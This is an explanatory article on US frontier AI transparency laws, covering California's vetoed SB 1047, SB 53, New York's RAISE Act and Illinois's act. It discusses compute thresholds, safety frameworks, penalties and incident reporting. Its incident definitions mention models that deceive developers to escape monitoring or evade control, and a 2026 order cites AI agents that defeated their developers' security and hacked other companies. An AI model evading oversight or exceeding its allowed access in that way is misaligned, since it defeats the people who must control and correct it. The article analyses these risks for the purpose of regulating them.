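# Frontier AI transparency laws after the veto of California's SB 1047

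## Safety frameworks and the ways a law can regulate a developer

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe, and to tell the government when something goes badly wrong. California enacted the first such law in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. The American laws grew out of the failure of SB 1047, a California bill with stricter duties that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They rely on a document called a safety framework, which each company writes for itself. The open question about these laws is whether publishing a framework binds the company that wrote it.

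### Which models and companies the laws cover

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, describe frontier models as highly capable general-purpose AI models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). This description works badly as a legal test because a company would have to compare its model with every rival's before it knew whether the law applied.

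Legislators instead chose to measure training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications a developer's computers perform as they repeatedly adjust a model's billions of internal numbers, which the developer can count. Under SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips running continuously at that speed would take just under four months.

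*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, describes such a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares one measured quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, also used 10^26. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, above which regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk".

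One reason to regulate by training compute is that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these runs, calls compute a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with scores on standard tests. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, which is when it needs to know its legal position. But compute is only loosely linked to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a rough guide to capability, which is itself a rough guide to risk.

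The compute threshold also misses some worrying models. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can also shift computing from training a model to running it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a model trained with 10^24 operations may reach a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 if it reasons longer or tries a problem many times. None of the thresholds the paper surveys counts the computing used to run a model.

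A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in 20 months. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and Singer and Phillips-Robins expected the other major laboratories to pass that threshold soon. Epoch AI warns that regulators will either face a large number of qualifying models or have to keep raising the threshold. California addresses this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions.

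The researcher Sara Hooker doubted the whole approach because of these weaknesses. Heim and Koessler (2024) reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the criticism misunderstands the purpose of a threshold. Their argument is stronger if compute is used only to select models for closer examination than if anyone treats a model below the threshold as safe.

Lawmakers add a revenue threshold because a compute threshold alone would cover companies they don't want to regulate as heavily. The California legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". SB 53 therefore reserves its heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company with a frontier model still has to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents.

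SB 1047 had used training cost rather than company revenue. In the version that AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, a newly trained model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. As computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations eventually costs less than $100 million and is no longer covered, so a cost test partly corrects for a compute threshold that becomes outdated. A revenue test ignores the model's cost and is easy to check against accounts, but a laboratory with billions from investors and few sales would escape most of the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a related worry that companies might arrange their training or corporate structure to stay just under either threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models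 from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that a further law may then be necessary.

### How safety frameworks began and what they contain

Companies were writing safety frameworks before any American law required one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and set stricter precautions at each higher level. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release.

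In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies made this practice a shared promise, though not a legally binding one. They agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below thresholds they chose themselves. In 2025 the California legislature described frameworks as an industry best practice among the major developers, but found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word.

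A typical framework has four parts. The first is a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the risk became serious. For biological weapons, the threshold might be giving a person with little training real help in making a known pathogen. A capability threshold determines what precautions a company takes with a particular model, whereas the compute threshold in a statute determines which companies the law covers. The second part is a set of tests that show whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. Biologists might question the model at length, or the company might compare how far novices get with and without the model's help.

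If the model crosses the threshold, the framework prescribes safeguards. Some limit misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Others guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. The last part of the framework is a rule for deciding on release based on the test results and safeguards. The rule may be firm, barring release until the safeguards for that level are in place, or soft, letting an executive or a committee weigh the results against other considerations.

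A framework constrains a developer mostly through that last part. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model. But none of the topics the statute lists sets a point at which the developer must decide against deployment.

### Five legal tools

A legislature can influence what an AI developer does in several ways, which differ in who has to act, whether they act before or after harm, and where the money goes.

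A conduct mandate tells the developer what it must or must not do. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. Under such a mandate, the developer has to act before anyone gets hurt, and it owes no payment as long as it complies. The mandate is demanding because the standard comes from outside the company, so a court could find that a developer broke the law even if it sincerely thought its model was safe enough.

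A disclosure duty also applies before harm occurs and involves no payment, but it requires the developer to provide information. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A company that published an alarming assessment would still have met this duty, and could release the model the same day unless another rule prevented it. Pressure on the developer has to come from the report's readers, such as customers, journalists, investors and legislators.

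A law can require developers to report incidents after they occur. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must notify an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred. The public does not see the report, which is exempt from the state's open-records law. Reporting comes too late for the people already affected, but it is meant to let officials prevent further incidents. How well it can do that depends on what counts as an incident. New York and California list the same four kinds, three of which require that harm has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

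A state can enforce duties like these through civil penalties, which the developer pays to the state after a breach. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone suffered harm, and can sue over a missing report alone. The penalty goes into a state fund, so anyone who was harmed receives nothing from it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a smaller share for larger companies.

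Tort liability relies on the injured person to sue. Suppose an AI model carries out a cyberattack that shuts a hospital for a week. The hospital could sue the developer, and if the court found that the company had failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss, the developer would have to pay damages. The lawsuit comes after the harm, but the prospect of one can make a company more careful beforehand. Damages depend on the size of the loss, so they can far exceed a capped penalty, but the hospital has to prove its case and the developer has to be able to pay. Singer and Phillips-Robins recall that critics of SB 1047 objected to the new liability they thought it would create. The New York and Illinois statutes expressly create no private right to sue over a violation, but all three state laws preserve existing rights under other law, including the right to bring ordinary negligence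 claims.

### When the company writes the rule

The later laws combine these tools in an unusual way, because each lets a developer choose the content of its own rules and lets the state punish it for breaking them. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it makes failure to comply with that framework a violation that carries a penalty. New York and Illinois have the same two provisions.

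In form, this goes further than disclosure. A company that promises in its framework to run a certain test before every release, and then skips the test, has broken the law in California even if it openly admits the omission. But this is not a full conduct mandate, because the law sets no minimum standard for what a company must promise. A company that committed to the test can be penalized up to $1 million for skipping it, while a competitor that made no such commitment faces no penalty for the same omission.

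*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as leaving the design of safety practices to the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check the companies' claims. This arrangement also suits a field that changes fast, where a detailed rule written by legislators might be obsolete within a year or two. The published frameworks then give later lawmakers evidence to work from.

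Developers have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. Precise promises are the easiest to break and the easiest for an attorney general to prove broken, so a cautious company lawyer has reason to prefer words such as "consider" and "as appropriate". Under SB 53, a company may also change its framework without anyone's approval, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. How much a framework constrains a developer therefore depends on its wording and on whether the developer keeps it in force. Competition and public attention might still push companies towards firm commitments, as they did to some extent when frameworks were voluntary, but the statutes do not guarantee this.

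### Timeline of the laws

- **SB 1047, California:** entered the legislature on 7 February 2024; Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- **AI Act, European Union:** entered into force on 1 August 2024; the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models followed in July 2025.
- **SB 53, California:** Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; it took effect on 1 January 2026.
- **RAISE Act, New York:** Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
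- **SB 315, Illinois:** Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* records; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties starting a year later.

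## SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California legislature passed it that August. The final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. People who argued about the bill were often referring to different drafts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text, the version that reached Governor Newsom.

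Like the later laws, the bill required each developer to write and publish its own safety document. It also held the developer to a standard of care that a court would judge, and prohibited releasing a model that posed too great a risk.

### Covered models and critical harms

SB 1047 applied to newly trained models above its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and to companies that built on an existing covered model. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing created a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties. A company that fell short of either threshold had none of those duties. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would set the operation counts by regulation. It could not change the dollar figures, which would rise only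 with inflation.

The safety duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
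- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill never defined "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths or injuries were enough. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A model that repeated a textbook's description of a pathogen would not have counted, but one that solved a production problem the textbook left out might have. The model also had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an August 2024 guide to the bill, predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the same harm without the developer's actions.

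### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity strong enough for the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-funded hackers. It would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and switching off every copy under the developer's control. The developer would have set its own conditions for a shutdown in writing, and would have had to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, so the Attorney General would have had to ask a court for one.

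The developer also had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm, including harm from modified copies of the model, and what protections it would use. Companies could choose their own methods, but they had to state their commitments objectively and in enough detail that an outsider could readily check whether they had kept them. This requirement partly countered a company lawyer's incentive to keep promises vague, because a protocol full of phrases like "as appropriate" would have been hard to reconcile with it.

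The bill would have required each developer to publish a redacted copy of its protocol, show the full version to the Attorney General on request, and make senior staff responsible for implementing it "as written". The developer could still have revised the protocol, as long as it published any material change within 30 days.

A second set of duties applied before a developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The duties therefore covered a company's internal use of a model before its public launch. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release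 the model or put it to use.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill listed four matters for a court to weigh:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

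The California Legislature made these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". SB 1047 would have bound a developer to its published protocol, but following the protocol would not have been a complete defence. If a developer kept every promise in its protocol but never tested whether a cheap modification would remove the model's safeguards, and its competitors all ran such tests, a court could have found that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

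From January 2026, the bill would have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign an annual statement for the Attorney General, with an assessment of the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent critical harm even if the company followed it.

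The bill also gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, even if it hurt no one. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it. The bill protected employees from retaliation if they took concerns to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the company had broken no law.

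### Computing clusters and the state board

The bill would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a group of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 11 and a half days. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, and assess whether the customer planned to train one. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut off a customer's computing promptly. These rules would have given the state a way to learn about large training runs that developers did not report.

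The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The agency would have needed the board's approval before its updated compute thresholds, binding rules for auditors and safety guidance took effect, but the board would have had no power to license models or approve their release. Newsom later described it as an entity to "oversee the development" of these models, which overstates its role. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that depended on later funding.

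### Who could sue, and for how much

Under the bill, only California's Attorney General could sue over a breach of the safety duties. An employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a concern could ask a court for a temporary order against the employer.

The largest civil penalties would have been up to 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model for a developer's first violation, and up to 30% for each later one. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, theft or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety. Cluster operators and auditors would have faced much smaller penalties, starting at $50,000, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

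The Attorney General could also have sought monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees. Damages could have been far larger than the penalty. If the same developer's violation had led to an attack on a power grid that caused $500 million in losses, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 2% of that amount. Penalties would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund. The bill did not explain how damages would reach the people who had suffered the loss.

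The enrolled bill would also have let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, for any violation. The state could therefore have asked a court to block a dangerous release before anyone got hurt, though it is hard to know whether a judge would have granted such an order based on disputed test results. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, described the amended bill as allowing the Attorney General to sue only for an injunction, and only after a catastrophic event, but the enrolled text contains neither limit.

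The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that developers already have to take reasonable care under ordinary tort law, and presents the bill as a clarification of that duty. That describes the standard fairly but understates the change in enforcement. SB 1047 would have let a public official enforce specific precautions before any loss occurred, whereas a negligence claim requires a loss to have occurred. In *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, Gluck (2024) accordingly described the bill as imposing a form of liability on developers.

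SB 1047 would have preserved injured people's existing right to sue for negligence. It would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to customers, and allowed courts to disregard a corporate structure that a group of companies had arranged to avoid liability unreasonably.

### What the August amendments had already removed

Wiener accepted major changes in August 2024, a few weeks before the final votes. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists most of them:

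- Civil penalties replaced the criminal penalties for lying to the authorities. Until then an executive could in theory have faced a perjury charge over a false safety statement.
- The Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, disappeared. Some of its functions went to the Government Operations Agency, which the Board of Frontier Models would supervise.
- Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. They had to take reasonable care, a more familiar standard that looks at how the developer behaved.
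- The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning protected smaller companies that adapted existing models.

Lawmakers also narrowed the state's power to act before a disaster. According to Consumer Watchdog, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General sue for negligence before any catastrophe, and lawmakers limited that power along with other changes that Anthropic had recommended. In the enrolled text, the change appears mainly in the rule that large penalties require actual harm or an imminent threat.

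Legislative analyses from earlier in the year therefore describe a different version of the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written in April, refers to a state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models, which was a reasonable description of the draft at the time.

### Who supported and who opposed the bill

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and the youth group Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, also supported it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Hinton, who called the bill's approach "very sensible" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill in late August.

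Other prominent researchers opposed the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University warned that the bill would harm academic research and open-source development.

OpenAI was the best-known corporate opponent. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier AI, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The threat of departures was weaker than it sounded, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company had its headquarters. Meta and Google also opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, which feared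 its effect on young companies. Few startups could have spent $100 million training a model, though many build products on models that larger companies release.

That dependence explains much of the open-source opposition. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or control how other people modify them. The bill's shutdown requirement applied only to copies that the developer controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability as similarly limited to models that a company directly controls. But the ban on release had no such limit, and it required the developer to consider the risk from "derivatives", including unmodified copies in other people's hands, before publishing the weights.

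The definition of a derivative was also badly drafted. Read literally, it covered a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded the cheap modifications that worried people most. A court might still have decided that the bill covered them, because the protocol had to address modifications after training. Open-source developers therefore had good reason to be unsure how the bill treated these modifications.

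Anthropic took a position between the two camps. In July it offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and lawmakers adopted several of its suggestions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain and still had concerns. Supporters could cite the letter as evidence that a leading developer thought it could accept the bill's requirements, although it was not a full endorsement.

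Eight Democratic members of Congress from California took the unusual step of urging Newsom to veto the state bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. They argued that methods for testing and standardizing AI safety were immature and that the bill emphasized hypothetical disasters over harms already visible. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi separately called the bill "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*.

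Wiener's main answer was that the bill demanded little that was new. His office called it a "light touch" measure that codified commitments the largest companies had already made. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* describes those companies' promises to several governments that they would test for dangerous capabilities. But in the Seoul commitments, the companies had chosen their own risk thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking their word. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable, which companies could oppose even if they sincerely supported the testing.

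### The veto message and the replies to it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he accepted much of the case for regulation. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, called for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors, and said that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. He thus rejected OpenAI's argument for leaving the matter to Washington. His objections concerned the models the bill covered and the evidence behind it.

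Governor Gavin Newsom's first objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might prove equally or more dangerous. This criticism has some merit, especially against the $100 million cost test. The state could have lowered the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch unless the legislature amended it.

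Newsom's criticism of the bill's focus on large models is a better argument for a broader bill than for a veto, which left both large and small models without these rules. The bill used size to decide which developers had to assess risk, not as proof that a model was dangerous. Its ban on release depended on what the developer should have found in that assessment. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

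Newsom also feared that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security". A law on AI catastrophe could well lead people to assume that the state had the problem under control, but he gave no evidence that it would. He was right that this assumption would be a mistake if the danger came from a small model. The bill acknowledged some of its limits by extending whistleblower protections to models below its thresholds and requiring executives to tell the Attorney General how their protocols might fail. Newsom's concern also applies to any other partial safety law, including one that only requires disclosure.

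Newsom's third complaint was that the bill ignored how a system was used, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was correct about the fixed duties, because a company that used a covered model only to summarize meetings would still have needed a protocol and an annual audit. The ban on release was more flexible, because a harmless use would rarely create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

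Regulating AI by the setting where it is used works well for a model that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, because the law can place duties on the employer or the bank. It works less well for a general-purpose model that anyone can ask about pathogens from home, because that use happens outside any regulated setting and only the developer can test the model beforehand. Newsom did not address this problem.

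Finally, Newsom wrote that regulation should follow from an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and keep pace with the technology. The bill could adapt somewhat, since each year the agency would update the compute thresholds and developers would review their protocols. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". This reply appealed to the experts' standing but did not provide the forecast of capabilities that Newsom wanted, and in 2024 nobody could point to an AI catastrophe as proof.

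Wiener was more persuasive when he said that the veto message as a whole faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed these objections while the bill could still be amended. In the same release, the bill's sponsors focused on the danger of delay and the technology industry's influence, and did not answer the points about model size and deployment setting. Newsom convened a group of experts whose work led to SB 53.

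By September 2026, Newsom had a different kind of evidence. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies. In the order, Newsom requested recommendations on a "kill switch" for frontier models, independent auditors inside the laboratories, and wider incident reporting. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that some of these measures had been in SB 1047. In Pho's report that month, Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

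The recommendations that followed in November go further than SB 1047 on some points. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 would have left developers to write their own protocols and required the Attorney General to get a court order before the state could force a model offline.

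## SB 53, the law California passed in 2025

The experts whom Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group took no position on any bill, but the legislature drew heavily on its work, and SB 53 became law about three months later.

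### The working group's argument

The group borrowed the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. If a government regulates AI early, on thin evidence, its rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for proof, harm may occur before it acts. The group therefore favoured rules that generate evidence, such as published safety practices, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

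The working group interpreted Newsom's request for evidence broadly, including forecasts, simulations and the history of other industries. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. It also cited test results from the months after the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

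Much of this evidence came from the companies themselves, and the group used two older industries to show why that was a problem. Tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing doubt about the harm of smoking while their own research confirmed it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative. The group did not accuse AI developers of the same motives. It stated that "transparency alone is insufficient" and concluded that regulators should use the companies' expertise but have someone independent check their claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

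None of the group's eight principles concerns liability, including what care a developer owes the public and who should pay when a model causes harm. Its historical case studies mostly present lawsuits as what happens when regulation is missing. The group described litigation as reactive and piecemeal, and noted that tobacco companies' payments under their 1998 settlement, an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years, came only after decades of disease. It did suggest that developers with sound, independently verified practices would face less risk from lawsuits.

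### How the bill became law

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. He did not add the main transparency duties until July, citing the working group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final votes in September were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

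Nearly all of the law's duties concern "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

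- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet both the test for scale of harm and the test for kind of conduct. FPF's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a privacy think tank, wrongly lists them as alternatives. If a hacker used a model to help shut down a power grid but directed every step, the attack would not fit the second category, regardless of the damage. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but none would reach the threshold unless a court treated them all as one incident.

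The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere. This fits the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines.

### Writing and changing the framework

A large frontier developer has to have a safety framework on its website that describes how it approaches ten matters:

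1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
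7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards. On that reading, a company could probably cover the fifth matter by explaining that it uses its own staff rather than outside evaluators.

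Even a very weak framework would therefore satisfy the law and bind the company that wrote it. A framework could let the company release a model that helps novices make a nerve agent, provided the chief executive first signs a memo accepting the risk. The release would violate the framework only if the executive had not signed the memo. The company might still face a negligence claim if someone used the nerve agent.

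The legislature's findings in SB 53 state that the law is meant to create more transparency, and that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. No operative part of the statute requires developers to take that care.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The statute does not set a standard for the justification, so saying that competitors do less might be enough. It also doesn't specify which version binds the company during those 30 days. If a company dropped a test from its framework on 1 March, released a model without running it on 10 March, and published the change on 30 March, it would argue that it followed its framework as amended. The Attorney General could reply that the only public version at the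 time of release still included the test.

### Releasing a new model

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

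A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put this in the system card, the longer technical document that many companies already publish with a model. The duty may add little work for companies that already publish one, but they can no longer release a model first and publish the safety results weeks later.

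Two terms limit the duty to publish a report. Each company decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report, and explains in its own framework how it makes that decision. A developer that updates a model every few weeks could therefore set a high bar. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, except when the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. A company could therefore use a powerful new model internally for months, to write code or run research, without publishing a report on it.

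### Reports that only the state receives

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to see the summaries.

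The duty to summarize covers "any assessment" of the risks of internal use, so a company that has carried out no assessments has nothing to summarize. Its framework must describe how it manages those risks. The law does not require the framework to promise quarterly assessments, but such a promise would be enforceable.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The incidents listed in the law mostly involve harm that has already occurred. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports.

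Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. If few companies report incidents, the office may be unable to include much detail without identifying them.

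### False statements and redactions

SB 53 relies on companies' own accounts, and it tries to deter lying by prohibiting every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could cover an interview or a blog post.

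A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive relied on signed records to announce that the company had completed every promised test, and the records later proved wrong, the exception would probably apply. An executive who sincerely believed the same thing but never asked anyone would have a weaker defence, because the belief might not have been reasonable.

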